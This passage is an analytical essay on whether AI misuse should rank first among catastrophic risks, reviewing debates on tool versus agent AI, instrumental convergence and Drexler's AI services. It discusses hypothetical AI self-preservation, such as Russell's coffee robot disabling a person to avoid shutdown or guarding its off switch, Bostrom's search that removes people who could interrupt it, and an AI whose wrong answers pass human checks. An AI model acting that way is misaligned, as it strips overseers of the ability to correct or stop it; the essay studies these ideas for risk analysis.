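# Ranking AI misuse first because autonomous superintelligent agents are doubted

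## What follows for risk if AI has no goals of its own

Some people who study AI risk think deliberate human misuse deserves the most attention of all the ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. They expect AI to remain a tool that produces answers or performs bounded tasks for a person and pursues no aims of its own. They reason that any harmful aims must therefore belong to the people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known recent statement of the view that AI will remain a tool. Ranking misuse first on the basis of that view requires several further premises, some of which are open to serious dispute.

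### Four sources of risk

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help. Misalignment is when an AI acts against the intent of its developer or user, with no ill-intentioned person directing it. The paper's example is an AI whose confident answers pass human checks even though it "knows", in the paper's very loose sense, that they are wrong. An accident is unintended harm from error, malfunction or careless deployment. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a blackout because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

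Systemic risk, which some writers call structural risk, is large-scale harm that arises from how society adopts AI rather than from one attack or failure. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division into accidents and misuse left it out. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the system or the system behaving in an unintended way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added "structure", meaning the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions. Under their test, the cause of a risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same.

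Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is nuclear deterrence. A state can deter an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made it much easier to track an enemy's missiles and submarines, each side would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. A war could follow even if no AI system malfunctioned, nobody misused one, and the fighting itself involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is.

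Real cases do not always fit one category of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a crash that looks like an accident to show how incentives contributed to a technical failure. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to work, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

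Authors also draw the line between accident and misalignment in different places. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates misalignment from "pure malfunction", in which a system stops functioning as intended for some other reason. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put both unreliable systems and loss of control (AI operating outside anyone's control) under "malfunctions", so misalignment has no category of its own. They also warn that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

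Shah and colleagues group risks partly by which actor has bad intent, because the remedies differ. A developer addresses misuse by trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. It addresses misalignment by trying to train a system without unwanted goals and, in case that fails, by treating the system as an untrusted insider. Anyone who ranks one risk above the other is therefore also suggesting which remedies deserve more effort.

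"Catastrophe" here means harm to humanity as a whole, such as mass death across many countries, the collapse of civilisation or people's lasting loss of power over their own future, with extinction as the extreme case. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found both sides of the debate shifting between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential", and proposed keeping "existential" for human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that wrecked global institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill the survivors. The choice of standard can change how the risks rank. A deliberately released pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but fall far short of extinction, so a strict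 extinction standard leaves out much of the risk that misuse could contribute.

### Ability, autonomy and goals

A person who doubts that autonomous superintelligent agents will arrive might be making any of three claims.

- AI will not be superintelligent. This concerns ability: superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- AI will not act autonomously. This concerns how much a system does without people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that can plan towards goals, adapt over many steps and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight".
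- AI will not have goals of its own. This concerns where the aims come from. Goals of its own are aims that no developer or user intended the system to have.

None of these implies the others. A system could outperform every human expert and only answer questions, while a mediocre agent could run unattended for days.

An agent can also act autonomously on a goal that a person gave it. Suppose a firm instructs an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill by a third before Monday. The agent lists the firm's servers, finds the ones with little traffic, shuts them down, checks the new bill and continues until it reaches the target. Nobody approves the individual steps, but the goal came entirely from the firm. If one of those servers held the only backup of the customer records, the agent has done serious damage while pursuing only the goal it was given. Shah and colleagues would class this as a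 mistake if the agent had no information about the backup, and as misalignment if it had that information and deleted the records anyway.

People have long worried about this kind of harm. Swoboda and colleagues recall King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that he could no longer eat. The wish was his own, but he had failed to specify it fully.

A further difficulty is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power and resources are useful for achieving a very wide range of final goals, so a sufficiently capable agent would have an incentive to acquire them whatever its final goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the thesis against two objections. The first is that extreme power may serve a goal hardly better than moderate power does, and seeking it has drawbacks. They answer that the drawbacks would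 be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that extreme accumulation would serve goals with no limit in time or space. The second is that an AI may run on a bundle of competing habits without maximising anything. They answer that planning is too useful for a general system to lack, and that even habits can favour power-seeking if training selects them for their usefulness. They claim only that the thesis is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

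If they are right, an agent given a harmless goal could still pursue money, access or its own continued operation, even though nobody intended it to. The claim that AI will have no goals of its own is therefore stronger than the claim that machines will not be malicious, because it rules out unintended intermediate aims as well as unintended final ones.

### The argument in steps

With the terms fixed, the case for ranking misuse first runs as follows.

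1. A catastrophe that someone intends requires an agent with harmful aims.
2. AI will have no goals of its own, and so no harmful aims of its own.
3. Therefore only people can intend a catastrophe.
4. Therefore misuse is the largest source of catastrophic risk.

Steps 1 to 3 are coherent if one grants the claim about goals. Step 4 does not follow from them, because a catastrophe can happen without anyone intending it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways. In four of them, the intent to kill belongs to states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself, and in the fifth there is no such intent. Denying that AI has goals of its own rules out only the pathway in which the AI intends to kill, leaving the three with human intent and the one with none.

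A competent AI without intent may be able to cause a catastrophe, even where it is the main actor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden loss of control in which a single AI agent need only be competent enough to make and execute plans that end in catastrophe, not "intentional in its actions".

A little notation shows how much the argument delivers. Write *R* for the risk from each source, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. At best, the claim that only people can intend catastrophe brings *R*(misalignment) down to about zero. If misuse carries any real risk at all, it follows that

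*R*(misuse) > *R*(misalignment).

Putting misuse above every source requires two more inequalities:

*R*(misuse) > *R*(accident) and *R*(misuse) > *R*(systemic).

The first three steps have no bearing on either of them and provide no evidence about the size of misuse risk. Misuse moves up one place because a risk ranked above it has been removed.

The closest published argument to this one is the Argument from Human Frailty, which Swoboda and colleagues named and reconstructed from popular media. Its first premise is that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty. On this argument, reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk and is worthwhile for other reasons, so there is little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. "Frailty" includes recklessness, poor foresight in design and weak regulation as well as malice, so the argument covers human failings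 in general and does not rank misuse first.

One of their objections also applies here. If a defender traces the chain of decisions back far enough, every technological harm involves some human failing, and the premise becomes true but uninformative. Someone who claims that only people can intend catastrophe can similarly slip from "only people intend harm" to "people are always to blame". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) avoids this by using "misuse" only for cases where humans intentionally deploy AI to cause harm. Uber's engineers bore some responsibility for the crash, but they did not misuse the car in that sense.

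### What else the ranking requires

Anyone who ranks misuse above accidents has to believe that accidents stay small. Shah and colleagues defend something close to this. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce risk when there is no adversary, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede that this is partly because "severe harm" is a high bar. They expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Their definition of a mistake makes this conclusion easier to reach, because it covers only a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm. A long run of compounding errors by an agent would not obviously fit.

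Other assessments are less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require, and that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* treats pure malfunction as a potentially significant risk even if misalignment were solved. The premise looks fairly safe if one expects AI to give advice that people then check, but weaker if one expects obedient agents to run power grids.

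The ranking also requires that systemic harms fall short of catastrophe. Many plausibly do. Lost jobs and weakened critical thinking, for example, are serious but not catastrophic in the sense used here. The deterrence case is harder to dismiss, because a large nuclear war would be catastrophic on almost any definition. Even if the leaders who launch the missiles intend harm, the war is not necessarily a case of AI misuse, because they need not use AI to launch them. A defender of the ranking has to argue that such a war is improbable or that AI adds little to its probability, and the claim that AI has no goals supports neither argument.

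The remaining premise is that AI gives attackers large uplift even if it is only a tool. Uplift is how much AI adds to what an attacker could do without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have access to an AI model with people who have, for example, only the internet. If an attacker would have succeeded as well without AI, the attack is not evidence about AI risk.

Some evidence suggests that AI tools could greatly increase people's ability to cause harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite a demonstration by Urbina and colleagues, who took an AI system built to design therapeutic molecules and had it generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The system needed no autonomy to do this. However, making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, as sceptics point out. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of differing opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's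 argument that language models add nothing meaningful to ordinary sources of information on bioweapons. The speaker also argued that developing such weapons takes real-world expertise that AI cannot supply, and that even capable actors avoid them because of international bans and the difficulty of protecting themselves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, does not settle the matter. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This precaution does not show that the models would help much. The report also says it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold attackers back. On cyberattacks, it cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it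 leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

How much uplift to expect from AI also depends on which doubt about AI a person holds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse of a highly capable AI requires the system to do, to a sufficient degree, what its operators want. If the system is obedient and powerful enough to dominate humanity, whoever controls it has unparalleled power. So someone who doubts only that AI will have goals of its own can consistently expect misuse to be very dangerous. Someone who doubts that AI will become so capable has to lower their risk estimates for both misuse and misalignment, and it is then unclear which of the four sources of risk ranks first.

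### Order and level

A ranking shows the order of the risks but not their size. Suppose that two analysts estimate the chance of a catastrophe from each source over the same period and, for simplicity, that all the catastrophes are equally severe.

| Source | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.2% | 5% |
| Misalignment | 0% | 10% |
| Accident | 0.05% | 1% |
| Systemic | 0.1% | 2% |

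Analyst A ranks misuse first and thinks every risk is low. Analyst B ranks misuse second but estimates its risk at 5%, which is 25 times A's estimate, so B has far more reason to pay for defences against human attackers. If B became convinced that AI would never have goals of its own and cut the estimate for misalignment to zero, misuse would move into first place, but B's estimate for it would still be 5%.

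## 2012 to 2019: arguments that advanced AI would be a tool

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known early case for the tool view in 2012, when he explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worried about superintelligent AI. The institute's researchers expected such an AI to be an agent that maximised some goal, and they hoped to find a "Friendly" goal it could maximise without disaster. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could get this right at the first attempt. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the institute's safety argument, he would still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%.

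### Karnofsky's map software

Holden Karnofsky's alternative was to build AI that is not an agent. Readers of the forum LessWrong debated this part of his critique separately, under the title *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no incentive to trick the user into taking a particular route.

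Karnofsky described the two designs as pairs of instructions.

- A tool (1) calculates which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*, and (2) summarises the result for a person, including the likely effects of *A* and the alternatives to it.
- An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) carries out *A*.

The designs differ only in their second step. If programmers can separate the steps, they can always write the version that reports. Neither of the tool's steps instructs it to maximise *P* in the world, so Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say the tool wanted anything. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He also distinguished the tool from an "oracle", which the institute's researchers usually pictured as a confined agent allowed only to answer questions.

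Karnofsky thought people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because practically all existing software does or could. For instance, IBM's Watson acted on its own answers when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each. He said he was less sure that intelligence always divides into separate steps.

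Karnofsky answered several objections. One was that a powerful AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would turn it into an agent. He replied that self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool. Another was that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself an action. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and explain to the user why it recommended collecting more.

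The objection closest to misuse was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional caution out of short-sighted greed, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought the right response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. Karnofsky blamed people here, but this is not quite a worry about misuse, because the programmer may intend no harm and simply lose control of the agent. He did not discuss a user who asks a tool for a harmful plan, and his design would not prevent that. A planner that scores actions by whatever parameter the user supplies could score methods of attack as well as driving routes.

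### Trouble inside the planning step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied later in 2012. He allowed that a planning tool might be the best design, but denied that choosing it would avoid the difficult work. He argued that a general-purpose version of Google Maps would have to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of any action, find good plans without checking every possibility, and explain the chosen plan. Nobody knew how to build any of these four abilities. An agent would raise many of the same problems, so Yudkowsky said he would assemble almost the same team to build either one.

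Explaining the plan is difficult. If the tool reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check this by reading the sequence. The user might ask for plans that people can understand, but the program must then choose between explanations by some measure, and a badly chosen measure can do harm. Yudkowsky adapted an example from one of the forum's readers. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and close. In despair, the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and so counts as a success by the program's measure. The program only gave advice, and the patient had no ill intent.

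Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without waiting for the user's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People tend to notice the programs that require their approval, but these are a small share of all programs. This is a good objection to expecting advanced AI to be a tool by default. It is much weaker against Karnofsky's other claim, that a tool would be safer if someone built one, and Yudkowsky did not completely deny some difference in safety.

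Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, devoted a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to four types of AI system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues broad, long-term objectives without waiting for commands. A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, is software that does its job without being an agent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, quotes Bostrom's main passages on oracles and tools.

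Bostrom's doubt about tools concerned the first of Karnofsky's steps, the calculation. As AI improves, programmers can specify what counts as success and leave the software to find a solution. For a hard problem, the software may need to plan its search, including where to look first, which data to gather and how to use the available computers. A sufficiently capable search might produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of people who could interrupt the search. If the software acts on that plan to complete its search, it does the damage before the user has a report to read. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to set out to build an agent, because the programmers could then see more easily which criteria would determine its output.

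A tool might also lead to an agent without any hidden activity. In *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, an owner asks a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal. The best plan will make good use of everything the owner controls, including the tool itself, which is a very capable AI. The tool may therefore openly recommend that the owner let it act, and an agent results if the owner agrees.

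These were thought experiments, and nobody in 2014 had a system capable enough to test them. Gwern later added that the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw GPT-3. OpenAI trained that language model only to predict text, yet it could convincingly imitate an agent. This is reasonable evidence that agent-like behaviour can appear in a system without its designers intending it, but much weaker evidence that such a system would try to gain power.

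Bostrom wrote about misuse more directly than Karnofsky did. He warned that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended would be a source of immense power and might give its operator "a decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. The operator might hold this power illegitimately or use it against the common good. As one safeguard, Bostrom considered an oracle that would refuse to answer whenever it predicted that answering would have catastrophic consequences. He took the misuse of a non-agentic system very seriously while also thinking that superintelligent agents were possible and dangerous.

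### Why competition favours agents

Gwern accepted that tools might be safer and argued that they would lose anyway. Part of the argument is about speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. Let *h* be the share of the total time that human checking takes. If the AI's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

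1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However fast the AI becomes, the overall speedup stays below 1/*h*, where *h* is the human share of the original delay. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, so *h* is 0.5 and the firm can at most double its speed. A rival that removes the overseer does not face this limit. As AI improves, keeping the overseer puts the firm at a greater disadvantage, because a growing share of the remaining delay is human.

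Accuracy can also come to favour leaving decisions to the program. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked between moves that programs suggested. By his account, games from around 2007 were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and human players now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because the rules are fixed and everyone can see who won. A person who reviews medical or legal decisions may be harder to replace. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

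He also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, and offers a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also shows only that agents can match tools, so most of the essay gives reasons to expect them to do better. A system that chooses its own training examples can concentrate on the informative ones. A robot arm that tries different movements can build on its partial successes, whereas a collection of random movements may contain no successful grip to learn from. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

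Large language models have complicated this part of the case because they acquired very broad abilities mainly by learning to predict a fixed body of text, which is close to what Gwern had called a tool. Some people who accept that companies will build agents therefore think that a large predictive model will still supply most of the intelligence, with a smaller agent built on top of it. That would weaken Gwern's claim about learning but hardly affect his claim about economics, since customers who want a task done still have a reason to pay for the agent.

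Gwern also used Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, against him. It looks like a tool to someone reading a route, but the company behind it earns money when people use it, and Gwern thinks it doubtless runs constant experiments to increase that use. Its advice also sends large numbers of drivers down particular roads, which changes the traffic it then measures. He suggests that the whole system may be an agent whose objective nobody can easily see. YouTube is a clearer example of a tool becoming more like an agent. It replaced a system that predicted the next video a person would watch with one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations, though viewers still saw a list of suggested videos. The lead author of that work called it the largest single launch improvement at YouTube in two years, and described being able to lead users "toward a different state".

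Even if the route-finding program maximises nothing, the product that includes it may maximise something on behalf of people whose interests differ from the user's. That matters for misuse, even if "agent" is too broad a word for a product whose commercial goal belongs to the company and not to the software. The prediction about demand has also held up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes AI companies trying to make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

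### Intelligence without ambition

Other sceptics argued that even very capable machines would lack any motive to harm people. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that commentators had mistaken progress in recognising patterns for progress towards a machine with intentions. He said that a deep-learning system could label a picture of a cat, but did not understand what a cat was, or that cats resemble dogs more than salamanders. He also said that deep learning did not give a machine any overarching goals.

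Brooks's example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company, iRobot. It goes out on schedule, avoids stairs and circles a dirty patch until the dirt is gone. Brooks suggested it might have more volition than any other robot then in use, yet it does not distinguish people from furniture and has no concept of a house. A malevolent AI would need to understand the world directly, have hands or other tools that could outmanoeuvre people, and understand people well enough to outwit them. Brooks thought these abilities would most likely take centuries to develop. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

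Brooks's argument combines a doubt about AI's goals with a doubt about its abilities. His doubt about understanding now looks mistaken, since current language models can explain how cats, dogs and salamanders are related. Brooks also concluded that people were just guessing about when human-level AI would arrive, citing a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, which found that experts did no better than anyone else. If so, his own forecast of "centuries" was a guess too. His doubt about goals does not depend on the timetable, but he was answering a fear of AI that is "intentionally evil", and an AI could do serious damage without being evil.

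Brooks wanted people to stop worrying about malevolent AI and build better machines. His essay supports the premise that AI is a tool, but it does not mention misuse, so it gives no reason to rank human attackers first.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, argued that intelligence does not imply a desire to dominate. They wrote that people associate the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and have offspring. Zador and LeCun think this link is an accident of our history, since orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. They argued that AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals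 people set. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* similarly argues that people who fear a robot uprising have confused intelligence with a will to power.

Zador and LeCun thought people would "almost certainly" weaponise AI. They considered this more concerning than an accidental takeover by robots, and said the same of economic disruption, rising inequality, failures in life-critical applications and dangers that nobody had yet foreseen. They did not say which of these was worst, so their article ranks misuse above misalignment but not above the other risks.

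They also did not assume that AI would stay weak. Their worst case was a third world war, which armies of superintelligent robots might fight under human command. They wrote that we would "have only ourselves to blame" for it.

### The coffee robot

The usual answer to the argument from evolution is instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. If so, an AI could resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to LeCun and Zador in a public online discussion soon after their article appeared. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

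Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let *p* be the probability that the person intervenes. The robot then expects

- 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone, and
- 1 if it presses the button.

Pressing is the better choice whenever *p* is above zero. Russell's point was that the behaviour follows from the goal and the situation, without anyone having put fear, hatred or ambition into the robot.

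Zador objected that killing people is hardly ever the best plan in practice, because others would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun argued that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to include a way to add more safeguards later. He also argued that any machine would remain vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second AI built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

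Suppose we extend Russell's example so that designers subtract a penalty *c* when the robot presses the button. Pressing then has an expected value of 1 − *c*, so the robot presses only if *c* is less than *p*. Zador's retaliation works the same way. If someone stops the robot with probability *r* after it presses, it presses only if *r* is less than *p*. Russell's result is correct for the case he described, in which pressing the button carries no penalty or risk, but LeCun and Zador are correct that designers or other people can add one.

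However, the penalty covers only the action the designers thought of. Zador remarked that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with an impenetrable force field instead of killing anyone. A penalty for harming people would not discourage this, and Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Another participant, Richard Mallah, argued that there are too many such exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before getting it right.

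The two sides also disagreed about how often designers make this sort of mistake. LeCun compared an AI without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would build one. He argued that objectives can be corrected, since Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took the same fact as evidence for his side, because Facebook had connected a system with the wrong objective to billions of people and had needed to change it afterwards. Both readings seem fair, but Facebook was still able to change the objective, and the argument is about machines that might have a reason to prevent correction.

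Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. If Bengio was right, LeCun and Zador were arguing that misalignment risk is small. The argument for ranking misuse first would then require estimates of both risks, because it depends on misalignment risk being smaller than misuse risk.

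The appeal to evolution is also weak because the absence of natural selection is not enough to rule out power-seeking habits. AI systems have no ancestors that competed for mates, but developers select them through training, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this selection could favour such habits.

LeCun went further in the discussion than he and Zador had in print. "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such," he wrote. This claim is stronger than saying that only people can intend a catastrophe, because it also excludes accidents and systemic harms. He accepted that there would be mistakes, as there were when early jetliners lost their wings, but he did not believe that a mistake could threaten humanity's existence. He gave little argument for this limit. He considered AI a less immediate danger than society's occasional failure to keep corporations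 and governments in line with the common good, which sounds more like systemic risk than misuse.

Bengio turned the discussion to individuals, asking how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash a dangerous AI, through stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. He thought this worrying even without superintelligence. He also worried that AI would concentrate power in the hands of one person or organisation. Like Bostrom, he was concerned about superintelligent AI as well as misuse, and he thought it hard to deny that future systems might surpass people in ways that defeat attempts to give them safe objectives.

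### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether superintelligence would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that researchers had been imagining advanced AI as a mind inside a rational, goal-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed looking instead at how people develop AI systems and what they use them for. He set out the reasoning in short steps in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop that January.

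1. AI systems come from research and development, and what they do is perform tasks, or in other words provide services.
2. Developers will automate more and more of the tasks that people now perform.
3. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so developers will automate those too.
4. Automated research improves the technology that carries out the research, which makes further improvement easier.
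5. This leads to "comprehensive AI services", in which AI can perform an ever wider range of tasks and can develop a new service when someone needs one.

A hospital that wants to detect a newly discovered disease could send a request to a development service, which would collect suitable scans and train a model to read them. A separate service would test the model, and another would monitor it once doctors started using it. Each service might outperform any human expert at its own task without needing a plan for the hospital or the world, and the job would end when the detector worked.

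Bostrom had anticipated part of this idea and thought it impractical. He wrote that a modern economy contains an enormous variety of tasks, and that by the time programmers had produced special software for all of them, some would have changed. Drexler's third step addresses this objection, because nobody has to write all the software in advance if the services include one that develops new services. Drexler called automated service development a form of general intelligence, so "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

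Bostrom and Drexler both expected the automation of software development to matter a great deal. Bostrom thought it could let one AI improve itself rapidly until it far surpassed everyone. In Drexler's model, the improvement happens across an industry of separate systems. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes this as a recursive process that could still produce an intelligence explosion. Someone who accepts the services model can therefore share Drexler's doubt that advanced AI will be a unified agent and still expect superhuman ability to arrive quickly.

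Drexler's model allows for agents, but as one class of product that AI services can supply rather than as the driver of progress. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement in which he insisted that he did not mean to disregard concerns about agents, whose importance was "assumed, not debated". He therefore still recognizes the danger from agents, but rejects the idea that developers must build a superintelligent agent to obtain superintelligent abilities.

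One can infer from Drexler's model how misuse could happen in such a world, though he does not claim this himself. A person with harmful aims could divide a project into requests that each look ordinary and send each one to a different service, none of which would have a record of the whole. The lack of a central agent would then hurt defenders, because no single system would have enough information to detect the plan. However, a provider could check customers and refuse certain requests. How dangerous the services would be depends on who can buy them and under what conditions, which the model does not specify.

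Critics have mostly attacked Drexler's expectation that people would be content with services. Gwern reads him as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency, the opposite of Gwern's own forecast. Drexler holds that a general agent offers no compelling value beyond what services can provide, while services offer more opportunities for safety. A common objection is that this may be true for the economy as a whole but false for an individual. A person who wants more money from any source would gain a great deal from an agent that could pursue profit by any means it found, with little supervision. The agent could work out what to do on its own, whereas a person using bounded services has to know what to request.

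*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that anyone who knows how to build safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build unsafe agents. It treats this as a danger for nearly every approach to AI safety, not a particular flaw in Drexler's. But it means that having safe services would not prevent someone from using them to build something unsafe.

The hospital's services might also not stay separate in use. If each one passes its results to the next without waiting for a person, together they can pursue a goal over many steps. Whether to call the combination an agent or a set of services is then partly a matter of description. The safety benefit depends on how the services are connected, including whether a person can inspect and stop what passes between them.

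### If developers build agents

Karnofsky, the sceptics about motive and Drexler could all correctly say that the AI of their time mostly behaved like a tool. But each would have to respond differently to the news that developers were building capable agents.

Karnofsky saw the tool as a design that people could choose, and he expected it to be the normal one. Widespread agents would prove that forecast wrong. This would not affect his claim that a tool is safer, but tools would protect fewer people, because one company's decision to build only tools does not restrain another company's agent. Later proposals for non-agentic AI as a safety policy face the same difficulty. If agents were widespread, the security measures Karnofsky suggested for stopping reckless programmers would matter more than the tool design itself.

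If AI agents arrived, Brooks would have to give up his timetable, but Zador and LeCun's claim about motive could still hold, because an agent could spend a week carrying out its user's instructions without any wish to survive or dominate. Their claim would be in doubt only if agents with ordinary goals began to seek resources or resist correction because doing so helped them succeed. That would undermine the second step of the argument for ranking misuse first, which holds that AI will have no goals of its own. Settling the question would require observing how agents behave, and in 2019 there was little to observe.

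Drexler forecast the structure of an industry, and such a forecast can be partly wrong. His would hold if a few agents existed among thousands of specialised services, but not if the most capable systems were general agents and people bought those instead of services. If companies built their agents out of specialised services, he might have described the components correctly while the finished products carried the risks he had hoped people could avoid.

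Misuse is no less dangerous in any of these cases. A person with harmful aims can instruct an agent as well as a tool, and may need less skill with an agent because it carries out steps the person would otherwise have to do.

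## 2023 to early 2025: critics of extinction warnings point to human misuse

Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the dispute about tools and agents became public. The Center for AI Safety (2023), in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, announced on 30 May that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. People with very different fears could sign it because it did not specify what would cause the extinction. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, linked it to growing worry about AI systems outsmarting humans and running wild.

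Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the extinction statement, wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that AI and robots worried him because they act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind. He expected new security risks long before any superintelligence, and quoted a joke by Rodney Brooks that grumpy machines and annoying machines would come first. He also said he should learn not to sign group statements. A class break needs an attacker, so fear of misuse could lead someone to sign the extinction statement as well as to criticise it.

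### The one risk Andreessen accepted

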